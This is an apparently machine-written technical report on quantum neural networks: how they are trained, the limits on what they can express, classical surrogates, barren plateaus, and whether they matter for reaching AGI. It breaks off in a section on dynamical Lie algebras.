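# Quantum neural networks and the path to artificial general intelligence

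## The question and how a quantum neural network works

A quantum neural network is a program for a quantum computer that learns from data. It applies a sequence of operations to quantum bits. Some of these operations have adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer tunes until the measured results fit a set of examples. The angles do the job that weights do in an ordinary neural network. Researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s, and small versions run on quantum hardware today.

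The question is whether quantum neural networks bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, and whether AGI requires them. The hypothesis is that they will make a real but modest contribution, and that AGI would arrive at about the same date if they never worked. Their contribution would be larger than this if large quantum networks can learn useful things that classical computers cannot practically learn, or if general intelligence depends on quantum physics. It would be smaller if nobody can train the networks at a useful size, or if classical computers can reproduce whatever the trainable ones do.

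### AGI and the critical path

In this report, AGI means an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Later definitions differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many definitions quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue for the research organization RAND, lists a looser definition, under which machines do most jobs as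 well as a typical worker, and a stricter one, under which they match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades.

None of these definitions requires a particular kind of hardware. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and judge a system by what it accomplishes in each, explicitly leaving open how it does so. A system could therefore qualify whether it ran on ordinary chips or a quantum computer. If AGI does depend on quantum hardware, the reason has to come from physics or the resources that computing requires, rather than from the definition of AGI.

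"Critical path" comes from project scheduling. *Ten Best Practices*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), gives the standard meaning. The critical path is the longest sequence of activities by duration, and it determines the earliest date the project can finish. Slack is how long an activity can slip before it delays that date.

Suppose a laboratory must build a data centre, which takes 12 months, and assemble a dataset at the same time, which takes 5. Once both are ready, it trains a model for 3 months, so the project takes 15 months. Building and training form the critical path, so a month's delay in either delays the model by a month. The dataset has seven months of slack, so it can be up to seven months late without delaying the model, and finishing it early doesn't speed up the project. If the laboratory rents a finished data centre instead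 of building one, the dataset has no slack and the project takes 8 months.

Suppose that a start-up offers a chip that would cut the training from three months to one. The laboratory does not need the chip to finish the model in month 15, as planned, but could use it to finish in month 13. If the chip ships in month 16, it will make no difference because the model will already be finished.

A quantum neural network could be a required step towards AGI or an optional way to reach it sooner. To show that it is required, someone would have to find a cognitive task that people do and that no affordable classical machine can do. To show that it is an option worth taking, they would have to compare it with the best classical method on speed, cost or quality, and show that it will be ready in time. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. The view under test is that the network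 is not required and probably would not save much.

The analogy is limited because a scheduler starts from a list of tasks, and nobody has such a list for AGI. But for each bottleneck that AI developers might face, we can still ask whether a quantum neural network would relieve it and whether something else would relieve it sooner.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, are complex numbers whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition. The result is 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the qubit stays in the corresponding state.

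Gates are operations that change amplitudes. The adjustable gates in a quantum neural network are mostly rotations, which turn a qubit's state through a chosen angle. Because amplitudes can be negative, different routes to the same result can cancel or reinforce each other, and a good quantum algorithm makes the wrong answers cancel. Gates that act on two qubits can also entangle them. In the simplest case, (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree. Describing each qubit separately can't capture this agreement.

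A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 50 qubits that is about a million billion numbers, which partly explains the hopes for quantum learning. That number alone is misleading, because measuring 50 qubits returns only 50 bits. In *When Quantum Meets AI*, a doctoral thesis on how each field can be used in the other, Hur (2026) likewise says that the size of the state space does not guarantee any advantage, and that the challenge is to get a useful answer with high probability.

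### The training loop

Mitarai, Negoro and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Circuit Learning*, set out the training procedure as a short series of steps, and the usual method still has this shape:

1. Encode the data. A set of gates turns the input, for example the brightness of some pixels, into rotation angles, so that the state of the qubits depends on the input.
2. Apply the adjustable gates, with their angles at the current settings.
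3. Measure the qubits, and repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. One run of the circuit followed by one measurement is a shot. The average over the shots is the network's output.
4. Compute a cost on an ordinary computer: a single number for how far the outputs lie from the right answers.
5. Let the ordinary computer choose new angles that should lower the cost, and go back to step 1.

Once the cost stops falling, the researchers try the circuit on examples that they kept out of the training.

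The repetition in step 3 has no counterpart in an ordinary neural network, which computes its output once. A quantum device gives only one string of bits per shot, as *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains, so the average must be taken over many shots. Step 5 allows a choice of optimizer. *Quantum Machine Learning for State Tomography Using Classical Data* (2025) mentions some that follow the slope of the cost and others, such as COBYLA, that don't use slopes.

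Farhi and Neven (2018), in *Classification with Quantum Neural Networks on Near Term Processors*, describe a concrete network that sorts inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Each run ends by measuring a single readout qubit, which gives +1 or −1, and the average over repeated runs is the prediction. The loss for one example is 1 minus the product of the label and the prediction, so it is 0 when every measurement is right and 2 when every measurement is wrong. They trained such a network to tell two handwritten digits apart, using shrunken images and a classical simulation because they had no quantum computer available. Nothing in the circuit resembles a neuron, but Farhi and Neven keep the word "neural" because machine learning had already adopted it, and they call the link to neuroscience only historical.

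The work is split between a quantum and a classical computer because present-day noisy quantum computers, which lack full error correction, can run only fairly short circuits before errors overwhelm the result. Benedetti, Lloyd and Sack (2019), in *Parameterized quantum circuits as machine learning models*, explain that handing part of the algorithm to a classical computer reduces the number of qubits, the length of the circuit and the time the qubits must hold their state. Chemists use the same loop to search for a molecule's lowest energy, without any training data. Algorithms built on this loop are called variational quantum algorithms, and a quantum neural network is one that learns from data.

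### One qubit, worked through

Take a single qubit in the state |0⟩. Rotate it by the input x, then by a trainable angle t about the same axis. The two rotations add up, and the state becomes cos((x + t)/2)|0⟩ + sin((x + t)/2)|1⟩. (The halves come from the way rotations act on qubits.) Score a measured 0 as +1 and a measured 1 as −1. The expected output is the probability of 0 minus the probability of 1:

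cos²((x + t)/2) − sin²((x + t)/2) = cos(x + t).

If the training data come from the function sin x, with inputs spread evenly over a full turn, training should bring t to −π/2, about −1.57, because cos(x − π/2) is sin x. Training minimizes the average squared error, which simplifies to 1 + sin t and has one valley, at the right answer. Training starts at t = 0, where the error is 1, and each round moves t downhill by half the slope. The error falls to 0.52, then 0.19, then 0.06.

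The ordinary computer finds the slope of the output with respect to t using only averages of measurements. It uses two extra sets of runs, one with t raised by π/2 and one with t lowered by π/2, and halves the difference between their average outputs. Here that gives ½[cos(x + t + π/2) − cos(x + t − π/2)] = −sin(x + t), which is exactly the derivative of cos(x + t). This method, called the parameter-shift rule, works for every angle in a circuit built from such rotations. The computer then combines these slopes with the errors on the training examples to get the slope of the cost function.

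All of this assumes exact averages, but a finite number of shots gives only estimates. Each shot gives +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its variance is 1 − cos²(x + t), or sin²(x + t). Averaging S independent shots divides the variance by S. The typical error is therefore |sin(x + t)|/√S, or about 1/√S unless the outcome is nearly certain. A hundred shots give the output to within about 0.1, ten thousand to within about 0.01, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many shots.

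Farhi and Neven state the same law in terms of the number of measurements required. To come within δ of the true value with better than 99% probability, a network needs at least 2/δ² measurements. When +1 and −1 are equally likely, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 6.6/δ², but the constant matters much less than the dependence on 1/δ².

Slopes come from the same averages, so they have the same kind of error. With a hundred shots per setting, a slope much smaller than 0.1 disappears in the noise, leaving the optimizer without a reliable direction. Barren plateaus, training landscapes whose slopes shrink exponentially as qubits are added, are a serious obstacle for this reason. Even with small circuits, the number of shots has to be managed. *Benchmarking Modular Optimization Strategies for Parameterized Quantum Circuits* (2026) compares optimizers on flower measurements, handwritten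 digits and the hydrogen molecule, among other tasks, and counts evaluations of the objective function separately from the circuit samples they use. Some runs used a 156-qubit processor, but those runs did not settle which optimizer is best.

The one-qubit network computes cos(x + t), which a pocket calculator can do with negligible error and without repeated measurements. Any case for quantum neural networks therefore has to rest on what many entangled qubits can do.

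### Three things called quantum AI

The phrase "quantum AI" covers quantum neural networks and two other things, and progress in one is often no evidence of progress in the others. In a quantum neural network, the learning model itself is a quantum circuit, and small versions can run on today's noisy quantum computers.

The term can also refer to a fast quantum algorithm inside an otherwise classical learning method. The model for this is HHL, an algorithm named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, who proposed it in 2009. It solves a system of linear equations, and its running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. Much of machine learning relies on linear algebra, so the result raised great hopes. HHL has no angles to train, but it needs a fault-tolerant quantum computer, one that corrects errors fast enough to run very long computations. Its speed also depends on strict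 conditions, including a quick way to load the data.

The last meaning reverses the relationship, with classical AI helping people build quantum computers. Half of Hur's thesis is about this. One chapter describes a neural network, running on ordinary hardware, that reads a quantum processor's error signals and estimates whether the stored information has flipped. The computation Hur's version needs grows with the square of the code distance, a measure of how much protection the error-correcting code gives, while the computation a rival design needs grows with the fourth power. This work bears on AGI only indirectly, if better quantum computers later help AI.

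### From brain models to variational circuits

*Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces quantum neural networks to 1995, in work by Kak and by Menneer and Narayanan, and reports that the original aim was to explain brain functions through quantum principles. That phase lasted until about 2007, when interest moved to networks that might run on a device and do something useful with data.

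HHL and the algorithms modelled on it dominated the early 2010s. According to Hur, attention then shifted away from them because they assume a memory that can feed stored data to a quantum computer in superposition, which remains an open engineering problem, and because classical algorithms later matched some of the claimed speed-ups. The hybrid loop, by contrast, could run on existing machines. Benedetti and colleagues credit one of its earliest forms to Bang and co-workers, who had a classical computer adjust a quantum device, scoring each run as a success or a failure, until the simulated system had learned an equivalent of a known quantum algorithm. Variational methods for chemistry and combinatorial optimization came next, and by the end of the decade Farhi and Neven, Mitarai and colleagues, and others had applied the loop to supervised learning.

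The experiments were small. Benedetti and colleagues list thirteen hardware demonstrations as of mid-2019. Twelve used six qubits or fewer, and the other, a clustering experiment, used 19. Mitarai and colleagues trained a simulated six-qubit circuit to fit curves such as x² and sin x.

Processors have grown a great deal since then, but most quantum neural networks still run as simulations on classical computers, according to Sun and colleagues. They say a practical benefit would require one of two conditions. Either the data must already exist as quantum states and quantum operations must run about as fast as classical ones, or converting ordinary data must take so little computing that the whole job still uses fewer resources than a classical computer would. As far as they know, neither condition is met today, and they describe most results in the field as expectations of how the networks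 might perform once a suitable machine exists. The faster training and better accuracy mentioned in their survey's introduction are hopes about future hardware, so the unmet conditions are a better guide to where the field stands.

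## What a quantum neural network can compute that a classical model cannot

The usual argument for quantum neural networks is that n qubits are described by 2ⁿ amplitudes, so a model with that many amplitudes should be able to represent patterns that smaller models miss.

A large internal space is common and isn't useful by itself. Fifty coin tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, so listing their probabilities takes as many numbers as listing the amplitudes of 50 qubits, but no one expects the coins to compute much. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel, but having more of them doesn't make the wrong answers cancel. Sun and colleagues point out that classical networks also work in high-dimensional vector spaces, so using a Hilbert space, the kind of vector space that quantum states occupy, is not the key difference. One difference they find is that a classical network learns how to represent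 its input, layer by layer, whereas a quantum network usually receives its input through a simple, fixed encoding.

Encoding and measurement also limit how a quantum neural network can use its state space. The network outputs only an average of measured bits, and the encoding restricts how that average can depend on the input, whatever operations the circuit performs in between.

### How the encoding limits the output

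Schuld, Sweke and Meyer (2020), in *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power*, worked out this limit exactly. For an input x that enters through ordinary rotation gates, the network's expected output always has the form

f(x) = Σ c_ω e^{iωx},

which is a weighted sum of waves. The encoding gates alone fix the available frequencies ω. The coefficients c_ω depend on the whole circuit, including the trainable gates, so training can change only how much of each wave the output contains.

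A rotation by x multiplies one part of the qubit's state by e^{ix/2} and the other by e^{−ix/2}. Each path through the circuit picks up one such factor per encoding gate, so its amplitude contains a factor e^{isx}, where s is a sum of halves, each positive or negative. The average output adds up products of one amplitude and the conjugate of another, and each product depends on x only through the difference between the two values of s. With one encoding gate, that difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the output has the form A sin(x + B) + C, even if the circuit has a thousand qubits and no classical computer could simulate it.

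Encoding the same input several times, a technique called data re-uploading, adds frequencies. The one-qubit network in the previous section encoded x once and produced cos(x + t). If it encodes x twice and every rotation is about the same axis, the angles add up to give cos(2x + t), which only replaces a slow wave with a faster one. A mixture requires rotations about other axes. Call the original axis Y, and rotate the qubit by s about X, by x about Y, by t about Z, and by x about Y again. The expected output becomes

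½ cos s (1 − cos t) + ½ cos s (1 + cos t) cos 2x − sin s sin t sin x.

The output now contains a constant, a wave of frequency 1 and a wave of frequency 2. Setting s and t to 0 leaves cos 2x, and setting both to π/2 leaves −sin x, but no setting gives cos 3x. The circuit also can't mix the three terms freely. Neither 1 − cos t nor 1 + cos t can be negative, so the constant and the cos 2x term never have opposite signs, and the circuit can't fit 0.3 cos 2x − 0.3. According to Schuld and colleagues, controlling all frequencies up to K freely takes at least 2K + 1 adjustable parameters. That means at least five here, and this circuit has two.

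A circuit that encodes the input x r times with identical gates can reach frequencies up to r. One qubit that receives x five times in a row reaches the same frequencies as five qubits that receive it once each, even though the single qubit has two dimensions and the five qubits have 32. In Schuld and colleagues' simulations, both arrangements failed to fit a five-frequency target with one encoding and fitted it almost perfectly with five. Mixing different encoding gates can widen the range much faster, up to about 4ᴸ/2 frequencies for L single-qubit gates, but the circuit then needs exponentially many parameters to control them freely.

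A quantum neural network with enough encodings of its input and sufficiently flexible trainable gates can approximate any reasonable function on an interval. The proof assumes that the trainable part can perform any operation on all the qubits, which may take exponentially many gates. Schuld and colleagues leave open whether circuits of practical length have the same property. Ordinary neural networks and Fourier series can also approximate any such function, so this property would not distinguish quantum networks from classical models.

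Re-uploading has since been extended to inputs that are themselves quantum states. Repeating an input is harder there because, as *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Cha, Park and Lee (2026), in *Re-uploading quantum data*, have one working qubit interact with a series of freshly prepared copies of the input state, resetting the input register between them. They prove that this can approximate any bounded continuous function of the input state, given enough copies and layers. The result matters for data that starts out quantum, such as the output of a physics experiment, rather than for text and images, which are classical.

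### Quantum kernels

A quantum computer can also use the large space only to measure how similar two inputs are. A kernel is a function that scores similarity, and a kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training example. In the standard quantum version, the kernel is |⟨x|x′⟩|², the squared overlap between the states that encode the two inputs. A classical computer then fits the weight given to each training example, a problem with no poor local minima where the fit could get stuck.

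For a single rotated qubit, the kernel is cos²((x − x′)/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for opposite ones. If n qubits each encode one feature of the input, the kernel is the product of n such factors. Each factor averages ½ over random inputs, so the product averages 1/2ⁿ, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 qubits. A device would need roughly 10¹⁵ shots to distinguish a typical value from zero. More dimensions make this model worse, because every input looks unlike every other and the training examples give no information about new ones. This kernel is also easy to compute classically, because it is a product of squared cosines. Kernels from entangling encodings can be much harder to compute, but *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) found the same loss of similarity in common encodings, including entangling ones.

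### Classical copies of a trained network

If a network's output is a sum of known waves, a classical computer can store their coefficients and reproduce the output without the quantum device. *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models* (Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer, 2022) calls such a copy a classical surrogate. By its definition, the copy must, with high probability, stay within a chosen error of the original on every possible input, and the work needed to produce it must grow only moderately with the size of the quantum model.

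Their method is to run the trained network on an evenly spaced grid of inputs and solve for the coefficients. If the highest frequency is 2, as in the example above, five input values are enough. But each added feature multiplies the number of grid points. Ten features with five values each require about 10 million points, and twenty require about 95 trillion. For a fixed, small number of features, the method scales well as the circuit grows, but it is impractical for a photograph with thousands of pixels.

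When a classical surrogate exists, any quantum advantage has to appear during training, since predictions no longer need the quantum computer. But a researcher can also skip the circuit and fit the surrogate's coefficients to the data directly. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with no suboptimal local minima, and its best solution fits the training data at least as well as any setting of the quantum circuit could.

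Schreiber and colleagues compared quantum models with their classical surrogates on a synthetic dataset, outputs sampled from a random quantum circuit, and California house prices. The surrogate always reached a lower training loss, and they saw no quantum advantage in training or prediction. Adding parameters helped the quantum model train better on the synthetic and circuit-generated data, but also made it behave more like its surrogate. They used standard circuit templates on modest problems, so a more carefully designed circuit might do better.

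Any advantage from such a circuit would have to come from a useful restriction on the functions it can produce. *Contextuality and inductive bias in quantum machine learning* (2023) notes that the surrogate family contains every function the quantum model can produce but lacks the quantum model's built-in preferences among them. In the example above, the circuit could not give the constant and the cos 2x term opposite signs. This restriction helps the model ignore noise if the true pattern obeys the same rule, but otherwise keeps it from fitting the pattern accurately. Nobody has yet shown how to choose a circuit whose restriction suits an everyday dataset.

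When a quantum model has too many frequencies to list, a classical computer can approximate it with random Fourier features. It draws a manageable number of frequencies at random, computes their waves for each input, and fits a linear model to the results. *Quantum Random Features* (2026) describes the method as a two-layer neural network whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. The method works well when a modest random sample includes most of the frequencies that matter. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026), a review, reports good approximations for many quantum kernels whose higher frequencies fade quickly. The method fails when the important weight is spread thinly over exponentially many frequencies, or is concentrated on a few that the sampling rule is unlikely to pick.

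*Potential and limitations of random Fourier features for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Sweke, Recio-Armengol and colleagues, 2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a classical model using random Fourier features to efficiently match a quantum model at regression, the task of predicting a number. Other classical methods may still match a quantum model that fails these conditions. *Kernel-based dequantization of variational QML without Random Fourier Features* (Sweke, Shin and Gil-Fuster, 2025) shows that in a wide range of cases a classical learner can use a suitable kernel without random sampling.

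A quantum model that is hard to copy classically may still not be useful. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) compares the coefficients that the quantum model learns with those of a classical fit on the same features. The quantum model adds nothing if the two sets are close. If they are far apart, it helps only when its coefficients are closer to the true values, since the difference can easily come from the circuit's own errors.

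### What training data can replace

The classical model described so far relies on knowledge of the circuit's frequencies. Huang and colleagues showed that training examples can also help a classical model a lot in predicting a circuit's output, even when the circuit is too hard to simulate.

In their simplest case, the input is a list of p numbers, which become the amplitudes of a quantum state. A complicated circuit U then acts on the state, and a measurement gives the label. If a classical algorithm could compute this label efficiently for every such circuit without any data, quantum computers would be no more powerful than classical ones, which almost nobody believes. But written out, the label is

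f(x) = Σ B_kl x_k x_l,

with both indices running from 1 to p (and one factor conjugated if the inputs are complex). This is a quadratic function, and everything difficult about the circuit sits in the p² fixed numbers B_kl. A classical learner that sees enough labeled examples can estimate the function without knowing anything about U. The number of examples it needs grows as p²/ε² for an average error of ε.

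The problem is still hard, because the labels had to come from running a quantum device or from a natural process. And p² is manageable only when p is small. An input that filled all the amplitudes of 50 qubits would have 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. Huang and colleagues themselves call this encoding weak, and they built a more general test for cases with far less data.

The test compares classical and quantum kernels, which measure how similar inputs are. For N training examples, the expected prediction error is at most about √(s/N), where s measures how complicated a function the model must use to fit the labels. The classical and quantum values satisfy s_C ≤ g² s_Q. The quantity g, called the geometric difference, depends on how much the two kernels' similarity measurements differ, and a classical computer can calculate it from the two tables of similarities without the labels. If g is small, the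 classical model is guaranteed to be competitive for any labels. If g is large, the quantum model predicts better for some set of labels, though that set may have no practical importance.

The comparison used images of clothing, each compressed to as many numbers as there were qubits, and simulated circuits of up to 30 qubits. Classical models outperformed the quantum ones at telling shirts from dresses. When a quantum circuit generated the labels instead, the classical models were still very competitive and sometimes did better, even though only the quantum models could use the encoding that helped generate those labels.

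Huang and colleagues then fixed the kernel by measuring each qubit and comparing the results, rather than comparing whole quantum states. This projected kernel keeps similar inputs similar. On labels they engineered to maximize the effect of g, it beat the best classical model by more than 20%. This is a real separation in prediction from limited data, but the labels were designed to produce it, the lead shrinks as training data increases, and the quantum side of the experiment ran on a classical computer. Larger circuits would be too hard to simulate classically, but it is unknown whether the lead would hold on labels of practical interest.

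Learning from quantum-generated examples has since become a standard way to build classical substitutes for quantum circuits. *Learnable yet not simulable* (2026) distinguishes these substitutes from simulators, which work from a description of the circuit alone. It divides them into deep networks fitted to measurement data and simpler models with provable guarantees. An AI developer with a large dataset may therefore be able to train a classical model of a process even if the process is hard to compute.

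### The case for greater capacity

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*. They argue that a quantum network makes better use of its parameters than a classical network with the same number. Their measure is the effective dimension, which roughly counts how many independent ways of changing the parameters make a noticeable difference to the model's output, given n data samples:

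d_eff = 2 ln[average over θ of √det(1 + κF(θ))] / ln κ, where κ = γn/(2π ln n).

Here θ stands for the parameters, γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and F is the normalized Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each parameter and each combination of parameters. If a network rotates a qubit about the same axis by two angles in succession, only their sum affects the output. F then has rank 1, and the effective dimension approaches 1 as n grows, even though the network has two parameters.

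Abbas and colleagues compared networks with up to 100 parameters and between 4 and 10 inputs. In the classical networks, changing the parameters in most directions barely affected the output, while a few directions had a very large effect. The effects were spread much more evenly in the quantum network, which also had the highest effective dimension at every amount of data they considered. A second quantum network, with a simpler encoding that a classical computer can easily reproduce, fell between the first quantum network and the classical ones. They take this as a sign that the extra capacity comes from the encoding that is harder to simulate.

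They also trained all three models, with eight parameters each, to separate two species of iris flower. Across 100 trials of 100 steps each, the quantum network reached the lowest average training loss. A single run of the quantum network on a 27-qubit IBM processor, with fewer entangling gates to suit the hardware, reached an even lower loss, which levelled off after about 33 steps.

These results support the narrow claim that a small quantum network can get more out of each parameter. On classical hardware, though, a developer who needs more capacity can simply add parameters. The circuits used one qubit per input, so they had at most ten qubits and 1,024 amplitudes. Any laptop can simulate circuits of that size, so any advantage they had did not come from being hard to simulate. The iris comparison reported training loss on a problem that a straight line can solve, and fitting a training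 set faster does not mean predicting new cases better. More capacity can even hurt, and the guarantee that Abbas and colleagues prove for new data weakens as the effective dimension rises. They leave performance on several datasets and larger models to future work.

### Which circuits stay out of classical reach

The surrogate results and the data results both depend on the functions that a circuit can produce, and Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2025) classify circuits by those functions in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions*. They write the output as Σ C_k(θ) T_k(x), where the T_k are fixed functions of the input, such as waves, and the C_k are weights that depend on the circuit's angles. They distinguish two abilities that a classical computer might have. It can evaluate the functions if, for every setting of the angles,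 some fast program, possibly a different one for each setting, computes the output for any input. It can identify them if a single fast program does this for every setting, given the angles. In the two-angle example above, both are easy. In a large circuit, the sum over k may be short and simple even though computing the weights from the angles is intractable.

| Circuits | What a classical computer can do | Examples | Room for quantum advantage |
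|---|---|---|---|
| Simulable | Evaluate and identify the functions | Short chains of local gates; circuits with few non-Clifford gates | None |
| Surrogate only | Evaluate the functions, but not always identify them | Trainable gates first, then a simple encoding | None in fitting training data, for standard designs; possible in predicting new data |
| Fully quantum | Neither, in general | Deep circuits with many non-Clifford gates | Yes, with known examples |

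Clifford gates are a restricted set of quantum operations that can entangle any number of qubits, yet a classical computer can simulate them efficiently. Entanglement alone therefore doesn't make a circuit hard to simulate. Each gate from outside the set multiplies the computation required by the standard simulation by about four, so ten such gates multiply it by about a million, and fifty by about 10³⁰. Circuits with few layers of gates are also easy to simulate, because they create so little entanglement that a compressed description of the state remains accurate. To be hard for both methods, a circuit needs many layers and many non-Clifford gates.

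In surrogate-only circuits, the trainable gates come first and prepare a complicated state, and a simple encoding of the data follows. A classical learner can't compute the weights from the angles, but it can choose the weights freely by solving a set of linear equations, which gives the best possible fit in squared error. The quantum learner may use only weights that some setting of its angles produces, and Masot-Llima and colleagues show that finding the best of those is, in the worst case, too hard even for a quantum computer. The classical learner's search is easier because it drops this restriction. A quantum computer could drop it too, so the comparison doesn't show that a classical computer is better at the same task.

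Learning requires predicting well on new data as well as fitting the training data, and the restriction might still help with prediction. Some circuits of this type have a proven advantage there. *Quantum Supervised Learning* (2024) describes shadow models, which need a quantum computer for training and then run classically. Their advantage depends on the assumption that certain problems from cryptography are hard.

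The known advantages of fully quantum circuits likewise come from specially structured tasks, such as one based on discrete logarithms (a later section covers the proofs). Quantum learners can do these tasks, and researchers believe that no efficient classical learner can. But people can't compute large discrete logarithms either, and none of the examples is a cognitive task that people perform and classical machines can't. The examples therefore don't show that AGI requires quantum networks.

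This sorting relies on the simulation methods known today, so a new method could move a circuit into an easier group. It also groups circuits by the hardest functions they can produce, which may rarely occur in practice. Masot-Llima and colleagues note that when the angles start at random values, as they often do in training, many nominally hard circuits almost always produce functions that a classical computer can approximate. Some of these circuits output nearly zero for every input, so a classical program that always outputs zero approximates them well.

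## Why large quantum neural networks are hard to train

A quantum circuit that no classical computer can simulate is useful only if it can be trained. An optimizer has to find which changes to the circuit's angles reduce the loss, but in most large quantum circuits with random starting angles, the gradient is too small to measure.

### Slopes that shrink exponentially

*Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) studied circuits with randomly chosen gates. Researchers often started from these circuits because such designs suit the hardware and seem unbiased when nobody knows what the solution looks like. For a wide class of them, the slope with respect to any one angle is zero on average, and the chance that it is steeper than any fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of qubits.

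Suppose the output is the average score from measuring two of a circuit's n qubits, counting +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Half of the circuit's 2ⁿ possible results count as +1 and half as −1. A random circuit spreads probability over all of them regardless of sign, so the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The output is typically about 1/√2ⁿ from zero, much as the share of heads in many coin tosses is close to one half. The parameter-shift rule calculates a slope as half the difference between two such outputs, so the slope is about as small.

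McClean and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of the slope, which here is just its average square. If the parts of the circuit before and after the adjustable gate are both random enough, then

Var = 2 Tr(H²) Tr(ρ²) [Tr(V²)/2³ⁿ − Tr(V)²/2⁴ⁿ].

H is the measured quantity, ρ is the input state and V is the operator that generates the gate's rotation. All three are matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the simplest case, H is a Pauli operator, a product of measurements along the X, Y or Z axes of chosen qubits, and V is half of another Pauli operator. Then Tr(H²) = 2ⁿ, Tr(V²) = 2ⁿ/4 and Tr(V) = 0. For a noiseless input, Tr(ρ²) = 1, so the variance is ½ × 2⁻ⁿ.

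For 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, the square root of 2⁻⁵⁰. The error from S shots is about 1/√S, so it takes about 2⁵⁰ shots, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵, to bring the error down to the size of the slope. At one microsecond a shot, that is about 36 years to measure the slope for one angle at one training step. Ten more qubits would make it take about a thousand times longer.

A circuit can be "random enough" long before it is completely random, which would take exponentially many gates. The formula requires only that averages of squares match those of a completely random operation. The number of layers this takes grows roughly in proportion to n for qubits on a line, and to √n for qubits on a square grid. McClean and colleagues checked the effect in simulations of 2 to 24 qubits on a line. As they added layers, the variance of the slope fell and then levelled off at a value that dropped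 exponentially with the number of qubits.

Slopes can also vanish in classical networks, but they shrink with the number of layers, and developers typically deal with this by choosing starting values carefully or adding connections that skip layers, as Sun and colleagues note. A classical computer can also calculate a small slope to extra decimal places with little extra computation, without the repeated shots that a quantum computer needs. *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) explains why optimizers that don't use slopes have the same trouble. These optimizers compare values of the loss function at different settings, and on a plateau those differences are exponentially small as well.

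### What flattens the landscape

Depth is one cause of plateaus, but even a single layer of gates can have one if the cost depends on all the qubits at once. Suppose n separate qubits are each rotated by their own angle, and the cost is the product of all n measured results. The average output is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. Its slope with respect to any angle is a product of one sine and n − 1 cosines, up to sign. Each squared factor averages ½ over random angles, so the variance of the slope is 2⁻ⁿ. If the cost is instead the average of the n results, the slope for the first angle is −sin θ₁/n, with a variance of 1/(2n²). For 50 qubits that variance is 1/5,000, and about 5,000 shots are enough to detect the slope.

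The product still has steep regions. If all 50 angles are within 0.16 radians of zero, the output is above ½, and near the edge of that region the slopes reach about 0.08. Larocca and colleagues call regions like this narrow gorges, because they take up an exponentially small share of the landscape. A random start has a chance of less than 10⁻⁴⁹ of landing in this region or in any of the equivalent regions where one or more angles are shifted by half a turn.

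Entanglement can flatten the output even when the measurement involves only one qubit. For example, rotating one qubit of the pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 leaves its measurement results completely random. In a large, highly entangled state, every small group of qubits is almost this random when viewed by itself. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines both causes in one bound. For a Pauli measurement on m qubits, the mean square of the output is at most (2/3)ᵐ times a number that measures how far those m qubits are from complete randomness. Measuring many qubits makes the first factor small, and strong entanglement with the rest of the circuit makes the second small. The bound holds even for short circuits, provided their gates scramble each qubit separately.

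Noise usually flattens the whole landscape, including the gorges. If each layer of gates loses 1% of the signal, about 0.004% remains after 1,000 layers, whatever the angles are. When the number of layers has to grow with the number of qubits, the remaining signal shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

Li and colleagues also found plateaus in circuits whose outputs vary a good deal. A slope is a difference between two outputs, so it can vanish either because both are close to the circuit's average output or because they are almost equal to each other. They are almost equal when entanglement carries a gate's effect to qubits that the final measurement doesn't reach. A circuit whose cost varies may therefore still have angles that can't be trained.

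### The dynamical Lie algebra

The number of independent directions in which a deep circuit can move its state explains much of why it is hard to train. Each adjustable gate supplies one direction, and combinations of gates can supply more. For example, rotating a qubit slightly about X and then Y, then undoing the X rotation and then the Y rotation, produces a very slight rotation about Z, even though none of the gates rotates about Z. Combining every pair of directions this way, including the new ones, until no more appear gives the circuit's dynamical Lie algebra. These directions generate every operation the circuit can perform, whatever its gate angles or number of layers.

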